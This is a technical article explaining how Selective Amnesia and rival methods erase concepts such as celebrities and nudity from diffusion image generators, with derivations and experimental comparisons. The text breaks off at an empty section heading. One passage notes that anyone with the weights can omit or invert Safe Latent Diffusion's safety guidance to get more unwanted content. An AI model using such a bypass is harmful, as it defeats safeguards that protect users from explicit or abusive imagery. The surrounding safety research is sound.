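# Selective Amnesia and other methods for erasing concepts from diffusion models

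## How does Selective Amnesia make an image generator forget a concept?

Selective Amnesia retrains a generative model, such as a text-to-image system, so that it stops producing one chosen thing (the target concept) and produces something else (the replacement concept) instead. Alvin Heng and Harold Soh of the National University of Singapore introduced it in *Selective Amnesia*, a paper for the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It is one of several methods of concept erasure, which means changing a trained image generator, or the way people run it, so that it no longer produces a particular person, object, style or kind of content. Researchers in the field call this change in output "forgetting".

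The obvious alternative is to remove the unwanted pictures from the training data and retrain, but for large models this takes a lot of compute. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the compute used to train Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open image model, at 150,000 GPU-hours. Its makers had filtered explicit images out of the training data, but this only partly worked. On I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts likely to yield inappropriate images, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the older version 1.4 and in 417 from version 2.0.

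Training now takes fewer GPU-hours than it did in 2022, partly because chips are faster. The text-to-image model in *Know, then Draw* (2026) took about 6,600 GPU-hours on H100s. But removing concepts by retraining means repeating the whole process for each new one, and someone who has only downloaded a model doesn't have its training data. So researchers alter the finished model instead. Heng and Soh required their method to work from the trained model, without anything from the original dataset.

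### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained such models by spoiling pictures and having a network estimate the damage. They took a training image x₀ and mixed it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step t runs from 1 to 1,000, and ᾱ_t shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the image at the last step is almost pure noise. The network, with weights θ, takes x_t and t and outputs a noise prediction, ε_θ(x_t, t). Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². To make a picture, the sampler starts from random noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until an image is left.

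The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) added to the noise-predicting network in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. Each position in the half-finished image then produces a "query", and each word vector supplies a "key" and a "value". The better a query matches a word's key, the more that word's value contributes to that position. Rombach and colleagues also saved much computation by running the process on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands at the end. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars and found that the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, also contributed to the car's features, whether or not the prompt contained the word "car".

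Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blanked out the condition at random during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At generation time the sampler computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

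Suppose that at one point in the image the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and the guidance scale s is 7.5. The guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, far above both. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with w = s − 1, so their w would be 6.5.) Stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them. It also magnifies any trace of a concept that remains after retraining. If retraining lowered the prompted prediction from 0.5 to 0.25, close to the unprompted 0.2, guidance would still raise it to 0.575.

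### Continual learning in reverse

Heng and Soh took their methods from continual learning, a field that usually tries to prevent neural networks from forgetting. A network that learns task A and then trains on task B tends to lose its ability to do A abruptly, because training on B overwrites the weights it used for A. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

One remedy is Elastic Weight Consolidation, or EWC, from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They began with Bayes' rule for the probability of the weights given both datasets:

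log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

Everything the network learned from A sits in the term log p(θ | A). Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it by a bell curve centred on the old weights θ*. Up to a constant, that turns it into a penalty on movement:

−λ Σ (F_i/2)(θ_i − θ_i*)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare this penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value. The Fisher information, F_i, sets the spring's stiffness. To estimate it, one squares the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to weight i and averages the result over the data, so F_i is large if a small change to the weight changes the model's fit a lot. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5 if its F is 100 and only 0.005 if its F is 1. The method works because the stiffness varies between weights. When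 Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of scrambled-digit tasks, equally stiff springs left it too little freedom to learn the new task, while Fisher-weighted springs let it learn the new task and retain the old ones.

Generative replay is a different remedy that avoids storing the old data. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to imitate that data and mixed its output into the training for each new task. They first tested this on a chain of five digit classifiers, where each classifier after the first learned only from examples generated by its predecessor. Accuracy fell from 98.81% to 98.56% along the chain. The method suits image generators because they can produce their own replay data.

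Now the reversal. Heng and Soh split the training data into D_f, the part to forget, and D_r, the part to remember. The formula behind EWC then reads, with C for terms that do not depend on the weights:

log p(θ | D_f, D_r) = log p(D_f | θ) + log p(θ | D_r) + C

In ordinary continual learning the left-hand side is the goal. Here it is the starting point, because the finished model has already learned from everything. The goal is log p(θ | D_r), the weights that fit the retained data alone, and moving one term across the equals sign isolates it:

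log p(θ | D_r) = −log p(D_f | θ) + log p(θ | D_f, D_r) + C

The EWC penalty can replace log p(θ | D_f, D_r). The resulting objective is to make the target data less likely while keeping the important weights near their old values. But the penalty represents knowledge of the whole dataset, including the target, so in principle it also protects weights that the target depends on. In their diffusion experiments, Heng and Soh estimated the Fisher information on the same 5,000 generated images that they used for replay.

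Selective Amnesia needs replay because the rearranged formula contains no retained data, and in early trials the model got worse at drawing the retained concepts as training went on. The paper therefore adds log p(D_r | θ) to both sides. By Bayes' rule, the left side becomes twice log p(θ | D_r), minus a prior on the weights that the paper treats as constant, so the goal is unchanged. The right side gains a term that rewards good pictures of everything else. Images generated by the original model replace the missing dataset.

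The remaining obstacle is the term −log p(D_f | θ). Diffusion models and variational autoencoders, an older and simpler kind of generator, give only a lower bound on the likelihood of an image. Ordinary training raises this bound, which works because the likelihood can never be below it. But lowering the bound does not guarantee that the likelihood falls. If an image has a log-likelihood of −100 and a bound of −105, training can lower the bound to −500 while the log-likelihood stays at −100.

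Heng and Soh tried lowering the bound anyway, on a small variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They chose 0 as the digit to forget and kept the replay term in place. The model continued to draw zeros, and its other digits became much worse. They do not analyse the damage to the other digits, but one likely reason is that the bound has no lower limit, so training can always gain by lowering it further, and that gain can outweigh the other terms.

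Their way round the obstacle is to stop pushing down at all. They pair the target prompt with replacement images and train the model to produce those. This raises a bound, which is the safe direction. For a diffusion model the bound is, apart from constants and weighting, minus the squared noise error, so the loss to minimise is the sum of

- the squared noise error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c_f)‖² on replacement images, with the target prompt c_f;
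- the penalty λ Σ (F_i/2)(θ_i − θ_i*)²;
- the squared noise error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c_r)‖² on replayed images, with their own prompts c_r.

The user chooses the replacement images. For Stable Diffusion, Heng and Soh had the original model generate them from prompts such as "a middle aged man". In the small experiments, including the one on the digit 0, they used random pixels. The new loss worked on the 0, unlike the old one. The prompt for 0 produced noise, and the model could still generate the other digits.

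### What the theorem guarantees

Nothing in this loss acts directly against pictures of the target. Their likelihood falls because probabilities must sum to one, so whatever the model gives to replacement images under the target prompt it has to take from something else. Heng and Soh's Theorem 1 makes this exact. Write p for the distribution of target images and q for the distribution of replacement images, both under the target prompt. Let θ* be the original weights, which the theorem takes to reproduce the training data perfectly, and let θ^q be the weights that best fit the replacement images. Then

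E_p[log p(x | θ^q, c_f)] ≤ E_p[log p(x | θ*, c_f)]

where E_p means the average over target images. The proof is short. The left side minus the right side equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and whatever the retrained model produces. That divergence measures how badly one distribution stands in for another, and it is never negative. Corollary 1 adds that if the retrained model reproduces q perfectly, the fall in average log-likelihood is exactly the divergence of p from q, KL(p‖q).

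An example with two possible images shows the size of the effect. The original model produces image 1 with probability 0.9 and image 2 with probability 0.1, and the replacement distribution swaps these probabilities. Before retraining, the average log-likelihood of the target data is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.33. Afterwards it is 0.9 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.9, or about −2.08. The fall is 0.8 ln 9, or about 1.76 nats (units of information in natural logarithms). A replacement that gave each image probability 0.5 would lower it by only 0.37 nats. Random noise is still very different from photographs, however, because real pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements.

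The guarantee is limited. It assumes two perfectly fitted models, and no real network fits perfectly. It also assumes weights that fit only the replacement images, whereas actual training balances fitting those images against the penalty and the replay, which both pull towards the old model. Even when the average likelihood falls, the model can still produce the unwanted images. In the two-image case, the retrained model still draws image 1 one time in ten. The inequality also holds only for prompts listed as targets, so it doesn't cover a prompt that names an actor's best-known role but not the actor.

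### Tests on small models

How well the method works therefore has to be tested by experiment. Besides MNIST, Heng and Soh used CIFAR10 and STL10, two collections of small photographs with ten classes each. They trained diffusion models to forget the airplane class in each collection, with random pixels as the replacement, and then ran a separate classifier on 500 images generated under the forgotten label. If the class were completely forgotten, the classifier's average probability for it should be about 0.1, the level of chance.

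For the classes to keep, the main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. One feeds real and generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records the activity of a late layer. Each set of images then has a mean m and a covariance matrix C in that space, and the distance between the two is

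FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

with the subscript w for the real images. Lower is better. Since one number cannot separate poor images from a lack of variety, Heng and Soh also gave precision and recall, a pair of measures that Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, devised for that purpose. Precision tracks how realistic the generated images are, and recall tracks how much of the variety of the real ones they cover.

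| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Probability of "airplane" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, original | 9.67 | 0.390 | 0.788 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR10, trained from scratch on nine classes | 9.46 | 0.399 | 0.783 | – |
| CIFAR10, λ = 1 | 19.3 | 0.286 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| CIFAR10, λ = 10 | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 | 0.156 |
| CIFAR10, λ = 100 | 8.33 | 0.429 | 0.758 | 0.235 |
| CIFAR10, λ = 10, no replay | 126 | 0.030 | 0.268 | 0.737 |
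| STL10, original | 14.5 | 0.356 | 0.796 | 0.987 |
| STL10, λ = 10 | 18.0 | 0.378 | 0.713 | 0.019 |

At λ = 10, the airplane probability on CIFAR10 fell from 0.979 to 0.156, and the remaining nine classes had a slightly better FID than before (9.08 against 9.67). On MNIST, with λ = 100, the probability of a 0 fell from 0.967 to 0.058. Retraining took 20,000 steps on both CIFAR10 and STL10, compared with 800,000 and 250,000 steps for the original training. These step counts exclude the computation needed to estimate the Fisher information. Heng and Soh list this computation among the method's limitations, because a diffusion model's bound is a sum over every noise level for every image.

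Both safeguards, replay and the penalty, were necessary. Without replay, the FID rose to 126, which means the model had largely lost the classes it was supposed to keep. With a weak penalty, λ = 1, the FID doubled to 19.3. Both models were also worse at forgetting, with airplane probabilities of 0.737 and 0.700, although one would expect a weaker penalty to make forgetting easier.

The classifier may be part of the explanation. It was trained on real photographs, so its predictions on random pixels are somewhat arbitrary. On STL10 it gave "airplane" a probability of 0.019, well below chance, so it must have been favouring other classes in what should have been featureless noise. The large drops are convincing, but small differences, such as 0.156 against 0.235, are weaker evidence. Heng and Soh, however, interpret a fall in the classifier's uncertainty above λ = 10 as a sign that some information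 about the class was leaking back.

The improved FID on CIFAR10 is also suspicious because the edited model beat even the one trained from scratch on the nine classes, which should be the limit of what erasure can achieve. Heng and Soh found that the edited model's precision had risen and its recall had fallen. Its images were cleaner but less varied, which they interpreted as slight overfitting. FID, still the de facto standard, can also mislead in the other direction. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) showed that giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 more denoising steps raises a score for the quality of individual images but makes FID worse. Two thirds of that worsening came from a drift towards simpler compositions than those in the reference photographs.

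The loss of variety was larger on STL10, where recall fell from 0.796 to 0.713, about a tenth. This time the gain in precision did not offset the loss, so FID rose from 14.5 to 18.0. Heng and Soh blame the replay set, which they kept to 5,000 images because sampling from a diffusion model is slow. The model therefore trained on the same images repeatedly over 20,000 steps. Guidance may have added to the effect. They sampled with a guidance scale of 2.0, and if they also did so for the replay images, the model was relearning its remaining classes from images that were already less varied than the originals. They expected a larger replay set to help, but left that for later work.

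## How do the rival methods work, and what does each assume?

Four other methods for erasing concepts came out in the six months before Selective Amnesia, all tested on Stable Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion appeared in November 2022, and Erased Stable Diffusion, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not followed in March 2023. Safe Latent Diffusion changes how the model runs without changing its weights, while the other three retrain the model.

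### Steering away from a concept

Classifier-free guidance pushes every denoising step towards the prompt. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a push away from a written description of unwanted content. Their default description lists 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty", but users can write their own. At each step the model makes three noise predictions: without a prompt, with the user's prompt, and with the description S. The sampler combines them as

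guided prediction = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt) − γ]

γ = μ × [ε(S) − ε(no prompt)]

The sampler works out the factor μ separately for each element of the compressed image:

μ = min(1, s_S × |ε(prompt) − ε(S)|) where ε(prompt) − ε(S) < λ, and 0 elsewhere

(The published formula has "max" where this one has "min", but Schramowski and colleagues explain that they cap the factor at 1.)

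The threshold λ is meant to limit the push to places where the prompt would lead the picture towards the unwanted content. In the earlier example, the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and the guidance scale is 7.5. The medium setting uses a λ of 0.01 and an s_S of 1,000. If the prediction with the description is 0.6, subtracting it from the prompt's prediction gives −0.1, which is below the threshold. μ then reaches its cap of 1, γ is 0.4, and the guided prediction drops from 2.45 to −0.55. If the prediction with the description is 0.3, the difference is 0.2, which is above the threshold, so the guided prediction stays at 2.45. The test is rough because it triggers the push whether the prompt's prediction is just below the description's or far below it.

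Raising λ applies the push in more places. In the strongest setting, λ is 1, so μ is close to 1 almost everywhere and, ignoring momentum, the formula is roughly ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(S)]. This is nearly the formula for negative prompting, a common technique that replaces the unprompted prediction with the prediction for the unwanted words. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that the two often behave alike in practice.

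Early denoising steps settle the composition of a picture, so a push at that stage can change all of it. The sampler therefore leaves the push off during a warm-up, which lasts 15 of about 50 steps in the weak setting, 10 in the medium, 7 in the strong and none in the strongest. Momentum makes up for the late start. The sampler keeps a running average ν of the push and adds a share of it at each step:

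γ_t = μ × [ε(S) − ε(no prompt)] + s_m × ν_t

ν_{t+1} = β × ν_t + (1 − β) × γ_t

The average builds up during the warm-up, before the push has any effect, so the correction to a large unwanted area is strong as soon as the warm-up ends. If the push without momentum is 0.4 at every step, the strong setting's s_m of 0.5 eventually doubles the push to 0.8.

The method assumes that the model has already learned what the unwanted content looks like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise developers against removing all such content from the training data. The method also assumes that whoever runs the model wants the protection, since anyone with a copy of the weights can leave out the third prediction, or reverse its sign to get more of the unwanted content.

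Gandikota and colleagues put a similar subtraction into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, starts from the aim of making an image x less probable the more clearly it shows the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule replaces P(c | x) with P(x | c)P(c)/P(x). The next step is to take logarithms and differentiate with respect to the image, which removes P(c) because it does not depend on the image. A diffusion model's noise predictions can stand in for the gradients that remain, and this gives the value that the retrained model should predict for the target prompt:

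ε_new(target) ← ε_old(no prompt) − η × [ε_old(target) − ε_old(no prompt)]

Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 when prompted with the name of the concept being erased. The training target is then −0.1 at η = 1 and −0.7 at η = 3. A model that ignored the name would predict 0.2, so both targets push the prediction below that, further from 0.5. Guidance then amplifies this shift. If the unprompted prediction is still 0.2 after training, a guidance scale of 7.5 turns −0.1 into −2.05.

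The user supplies only the name of the concept. During training, the model being edited generates partly denoised images from that name, and a frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in each image, once with the name and once without. To erase a single artwork, Gandikota and colleagues instead add noise to the real picture. The user cannot choose what replaces the target. The loss has no term to protect other concepts, so preserving them depends on a low η and the choice of layers.

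Gandikota and colleagues offer two versions of ESD. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, which take in the words of the prompt, and suits named styles. When they used it to erase Van Gogh, his style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles hardly changed. ESD-u retrains the other layers, which shape the picture whatever the prompt contains. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from pictures in other artists' styles.

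That breadth helps with nudity, because a prompt can produce nude images without mentioning nudity. When Schramowski and colleagues compiled the I2P prompts, an automatic rating of the wording classed only 1.5% of them as toxic. A method that reacts to particular words would miss most of the rest.

### Changing what the words lead to

Concept Ablation lets the user choose what appears in place of the target. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) call this replacement the anchor concept. They ask for one that is broader than the target or similar to it, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, or paintings in general for Van Gogh. To erase Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing "cat", generated 1,000 images from them with the original model, and then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. Each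 training example consists of a picture of an ordinary cat, the prompt that produced it and the altered prompt.

The aim is to make the images that follow from the altered prompt match those that follow from the original one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each denoising step draws from a bell curve of fixed width, and the predicted noise determines its centre. For two such curves the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the centres, so the whole aim comes down to comparing noise predictions. The model-based loss does this directly, on a noisy picture x_t of an ordinary cat:

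‖ε_θ(x_t, "cat") − ε_θ(x_t, "Grumpy Cat")‖²

Strictly, the prediction for "cat" should come from a frozen copy of the original model. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues take it from the model they are training and block the gradient there, so that training moves the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" towards the one for "cat" and not the reverse. This shortcut assumes that the model's prediction for "cat" barely changes during training.

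The noise-based loss compares the prediction with the noise ε that actually went into the picture:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, "Grumpy Cat")‖²

This is ordinary diffusion training on deliberately mislabelled pictures. In principle, both losses train the model to make nearly the same predictions, since a well-trained model predicts the average of all the noise that could have produced x_t. But the actual noise varies randomly around that average, which is probably why the model-based version converged faster. Kumari and colleagues used that version for all their later experiments.

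The name "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so retraining on it could change the model's pictures of cats in general. Kumari and colleagues therefore included an optional term, the ordinary training loss on the same cat pictures with their original prompts. They used it for Grumpy Cat and for memorised images, which are training pictures that the model reproduces almost exactly.

Erasing memorised images also depended heavily on clean replacements. The replacement prompts were paraphrases of the caption, and many of them still produced the memorised picture. So Kumari and colleagues moved the worst paraphrases to the list of targets and filtered the remaining copies out of the training images.

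Concept Ablation can retrain the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, the text embedding (the vector that represents the target's name), or the whole noise-predicting network. Retraining only the embedding ties the erasure closely to the name's spelling, so a slight misspelling can still produce the target.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, act on the attention itself. In a cross-attention layer, each word has an attention map, which records how strongly each position in the image draws on that word. Forget-Me-Not takes a few reference images of the target, real or generated, adds noise to them and runs them through the model with a prompt that names the target. Training then shrinks the maps a that belong to the target's words:

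loss = Σ ‖a(target's words)‖²

The sum runs over the cross-attention layers. At each position the attention on all the words adds up to one, so any attention the target's words lose goes to the rest of the prompt. If "Elon Musk" has 0.6 of the attention at some position and training cuts this to 0.1, the other words' share rises from 0.4 to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues call this attention resteering.

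The replacement depends on the model's remaining associations. After Zhang and colleagues weakened the link between the prompt "James Bond" and Daniel Craig, the model drew other Bond actors. They wanted this result, but the method has no setting for choosing the replacement.

This loss leaves out the noise error, so it doesn't measure whether the model still makes good pictures. Training continues until the concept is gone, and Zhang and colleagues concede that some concepts need their own settings. They also found that retraining the whole noise-predicting network, rather than only the cross-attention layers, tended to break the model in fewer steps, and with broccoli the model broke before it had fully forgotten the concept.

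Forget-Me-Not also needs words whose attention maps it can shrink. Where no existing word fits, the user can first run textual inversion, which learns an artificial word from the reference images. The artificial word is not always better than an ordinary one, and for airplanes only the ordinary word worked.

### How close is Selective Amnesia to Concept Ablation?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) gives a general formula for retraining methods. In this formula, the methods minimise ‖ε_new(target) − ε_old(replacement)‖², so that the new model responds to the target's name as the old one responded to the replacement. The model-based loss of Concept Ablation matches this almost exactly. ESD fits if its reversed prediction counts as the replacement's. Forget-Me-Not fits poorly, because its loss does not involve the noise prediction.

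The rival method closest to Selective Amnesia is Concept Ablation's noise-based loss, which matches the first term of Selective Amnesia's loss except in how it weights the noise levels. Kumari and colleagues derive theirs by minimising a divergence, and Heng and Soh derive theirs by maximising the likelihood of the replacement images, but Heng and Soh prove in a lemma that the two goals are the same. Selective Amnesia is thus built on the version of Concept Ablation that Kumari and colleagues had set aside as slower.

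Both groups had also tried pushing the target's loss up, and both found that it damaged other concepts. Where Heng and Soh had used handwritten digits, Kumari and colleagues tried it on Stable Diffusion, minimising

max(1 − L(target images), 0) + λ‖θ − θ*‖

where L is the ordinary training loss. As training went on, the model's pictures of the target turned to noise and related concepts deteriorated. Erasing the Star Wars robot R2-D2 this way changed BB-8, another robot from the films, more than Concept Ablation did.

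This loss does not reward pushing L beyond 1, so an endless incentive to push further cannot have caused the damage, though it may have done so with the digits. Perhaps the damage occurs because the loss does not specify what the model should predict instead. Any change that raises the error will do, including changes that damage neighbouring concepts, whereas a replacement gives training a definite endpoint.

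Replacing the erased concept with another does not by itself protect the remaining concepts, however. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues retrained a model to generate pictures like those from the prompt "a photo of man" when given "Johnny Depp", which is also what Selective Amnesia's first term does. Details from those pictures then appeared in the model's images of other concepts. Their evidence is a handful of sample images, and Kumari and colleagues had better results with varied prompts and 1,000 pictures. Still, the result is a reason to include some protection for the concepts that are not being erased.

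Selective Amnesia adds most to Concept Ablation in how it protects the concepts that should remain. Concept Ablation's optional protective term covers only the replacement concept, so when that concept is cats, the term helps preserve cats but does not directly protect dogs. Heng and Soh replay images generated from 5,000 random prompts written by GPT-3.5, and they also apply an EWC penalty. Kumari and colleagues had dismissed unlearning methods based on Fisher information as computationally infeasible for models of this size. Heng and Soh avoided this problem by estimating the Fisher information for EWC from only their replay images, rather than the billions of images in the training set.

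Heng and Soh also claim that, "unlike prior works", their method allows controllable forgetting, in which the user chooses what the target turns into. But Concept Ablation had appeared with the same feature about two months before they first posted their paper on 17 May 2023. Their 36 references include Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD and Forget-Me-Not but omit Concept Ablation, and they posted a revision as late as 17 October. The claim holds for the three rival methods they cite, though the Forget-Me-Not paper does contain the Johnny Depp baseline.

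Kumari and colleagues asked for a replacement close to the target concept, whereas Heng and Soh deliberately used distant ones, such as random pixels for a digit and clowns for film stars. But Concept Ablation's loss does not enforce closeness, and Kumari and colleagues warn that someone could misuse the method to make "Grumpy Cat" produce Garfield.

### What each method needs

Selective Amnesia is also new in the range of models it can work on. It needs a model that generates images from a label or prompt and is trained by raising a lower bound on the images' likelihood. Heng and Soh's variational autoencoder for digits meets both requirements. It receives the label as a few extra input numbers and has neither guidance nor cross-attention, so none of the four rivals could work on it without modification.

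The advantage is smaller with class-conditional diffusion models. The ones that Heng and Soh trained on small photographs have no cross-attention layers, which rules out Forget-Me-Not and ESD-x. But Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD-u could probably be adapted to them, because both methods depend on predictions made with and without a label, and these models produce both for classifier-free guidance.

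| Method | What the user supplies | Weights change? | Layers retrained | Replacement chosen? | Protection for other knowledge | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Description of the unwanted content | No | None | No | Threshold and warm-up | Diffusion models with classifier-free guidance |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | Name of the target | Yes | Cross-attention (ESD-x) or the other layers (ESD-u) | No | Choice of layers, low η | Diffusion models with classifier-free guidance |
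| Concept Ablation | Target, replacement and prompts for both | Yes | Cross-attention keys and values, text embedding, or whole network | Yes, a broader or similar concept | Choice of layers, optional training on replacement images | Text-to-image diffusion models |
| Forget-Me-Not | Name of the target (or a learned word) and a few reference images | Yes | Cross-attention or whole network | No | Choice of layers, early stopping | Models with cross-attention |
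| Selective Amnesia | Target prompts and replacement images | Yes | Whole network, cross-attention only, or the other layers only | Yes, any images | EWC penalty and broad replay | Variational autoencoders, class-conditional and text-to-image diffusion models |

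## What did the first comparisons show about erasure, quality and cost?

The five groups ran their own tests on early versions of Stable Diffusion in 2022 and 2023. They chose different targets and measures, so most of their results are hard to compare across papers. Heng and Soh compared Selective Amnesia directly with only two other methods, Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD, on version 1.4. In most of these tests, Selective Amnesia removed less of the target than either rival, but what it produced instead usually matched the rest of the prompt more closely.

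### Erasing film stars

Heng and Soh retrained one model to forget Brad Pitt and another to forget Angelina Jolie, with pictures of "a middle aged man" and "a middle aged woman" as replacements. GPT-3.5 wrote 50 test prompts that included the star's name, and each model generated 20 images per prompt. Heng and Soh then ran the images through the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source program that recognises 2,306 celebrities. It looks for a face, then estimates the probability that the face belongs to a given person.

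| Method | Pitt: images without a face | Pitt: mean score | Jolie: images without a face | Jolie: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 0.606 | 12% | 0.738 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 14% | 0.005 | 12% | 0.033 |
| ESD-x | 35% | 0.020 | 33% | 0.034 |
| Selective Amnesia | 6% | 0.075 | 4% | 0.077 |

The mean score leaves out images without a face, so a method can score well while ruining many of the pictures. ESD-x left a third of its images faceless. Safe Latent Diffusion kept most of the faces but often distorted them, and Heng and Soh suspect that this explains its very low scores. Counting faceless images as zero does not change the ranking. The mean for Pitt then falls from 0.54 to 0.07 with Selective Amnesia, 0.01 with ESD-x and 0.004 with Safe Latent Diffusion.

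Selective Amnesia substitutes a replacement concept, so its pictures remain usable. Someone who asks for Brad Pitt laughing in a park gets an ordinary man laughing in a park. ESD steers the prediction away from the celebrity without specifying a replacement, and some of its pictures had little to do with the prompt. Selective Amnesia may add faces too often, since fewer of its images lacked one than the original model's did. Its replacement pictures were probably mostly portraits, which would make other compositions more like portraits too.

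Some images could still be good likenesses despite the mean score of 0.075. The standard deviation was 0.193, which means that most faces scored close to zero and a few scored high. Heng and Soh thought only one of the five highest-scoring images might pass for Pitt, and they list proper human assessment as future work. They give no score for the original model's pictures of "a middle aged man", so it is unclear how much of the 0.075 is due to incomplete erasure and how much to ordinary resemblance.

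The theorem behind Selective Amnesia covers only the prompts listed as targets, but in practice erasure also affected other prompts. After Jolie was erased, the model no longer produced her face for a prompt that did not name her but was about *Maleficent*, a film in which she played the title role. The evidence for this is a few sample images. Gandikota and colleagues measured a similar effect with ESD-x. They erased descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", one at a time, then prompted the model with the tower's name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in 38 on average after erasure.

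The user has to choose the replacement by hand, which Heng and Soh list as a limitation of the method. They also replaced the two stars with clowns and Van Gogh's style with pop art, but they show only sample images of these. Being able to choose the replacement also allows misuse, and they warn that someone could use the method to erase historical events.

### Erasing nudity

Nudity is harder to erase than a person because many prompts lead to it without naming it. Schramowski and colleagues collected the I2P prompts by searching Lexica, a site that stores images made with Stable Diffusion, for 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They took up to 250 prompts per keyword. Lexica matches keywords to the images themselves, so I2P also includes prompts whose wording looks harmless.

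To make the model forget nudity, Heng and Soh used four target prompts ("nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual") and replacement images of "a person wearing clothes". As in ESD-u, they retrained only the layers outside cross-attention. They then generated one image for each I2P prompt and, separately, 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a naked person". NudeNet, an open-source detector, marked the body parts in each image and labelled them covered or exposed.

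The paper lists exposed parts by category. The totals below are sums computed from its tables, and one image can contribute several detections.

| Model | Detections on I2P | Reduction | Detections on the explicit prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (version 1.4) | 809 | – | 3,845 | – |
| Version 2.1, trained on filtered data | 555 | 31% | 2,785 | 28% |
| Selective Amnesia | 292 | 64% | 768 | 80% |
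| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 204 | 75% | 1,363 | 65% |
| ESD-u | 133 | 84% | 254 | 93% |

All three methods did better than filtering the training data, and ESD-u did best on both tests. Selective Amnesia beat Safe Latent Diffusion only on the explicit prompt. One likely reason is that Safe Latent Diffusion's medium setting has a ten-step warm-up, and a picture filled with nudity needs changes to its whole composition. The comparison left out Safe Latent Diffusion's two stronger settings.

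These totals count armpits and feet as well as genitalia. On I2P, Selective Amnesia reduced detections of exposed female genitalia from 23 to only 16, while each of the two rival methods reduced them to 1. But NudeNet makes many mistakes. Heng and Soh inspected the 16 images and found that NudeNet was right about only 10. They also noticed that it often labelled men's chests as women's. Gandikota and colleagues found a high rate of false alarms for male genitalia. The small counts are therefore unreliable, though errors of this size could hardly explain the gap between 292 and 133.

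Gandikota and colleagues had earlier reported a fall from 796 to 134 with ESD-u, close to the 809 and 133 here. They describe their figures as numbers of images, but the match suggests that they also counted detections.

Many of the nude images that Selective Amnesia still produced came from prompts naming artists' styles or figures associated with nudity. Heng and Soh conclude that their method is better at removing "local" concepts, such as one person, than "global" ones. They suggest that the two competing methods benefit from working directly with guidance calculations, which are specific to diffusion models.

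The choice of target words cannot explain the gap, because ESD-u removed more while training on only the word "nudity" and changing the same layers. Selective Amnesia's safeguards may be part of the cause. Replay and the EWC penalty both hold the model to its old responses to all other prompts, including those that lead to nudity through a painter's name. Heng and Soh did not test this by weakening the safeguards in the nudity experiment.

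Zhang and colleagues also tested Forget-Me-Not on nudity, but on version 2.1 and on a much smaller scale. They trained on eight nude images that the model had generated from the prompt "a photo of naked". In the four examples they show, the retrained model produced clothed people or removed the person. In one, a group of smiling women replaced a naked man. They concede that the method has trouble with abstract concepts.

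### Damage to the rest of the model

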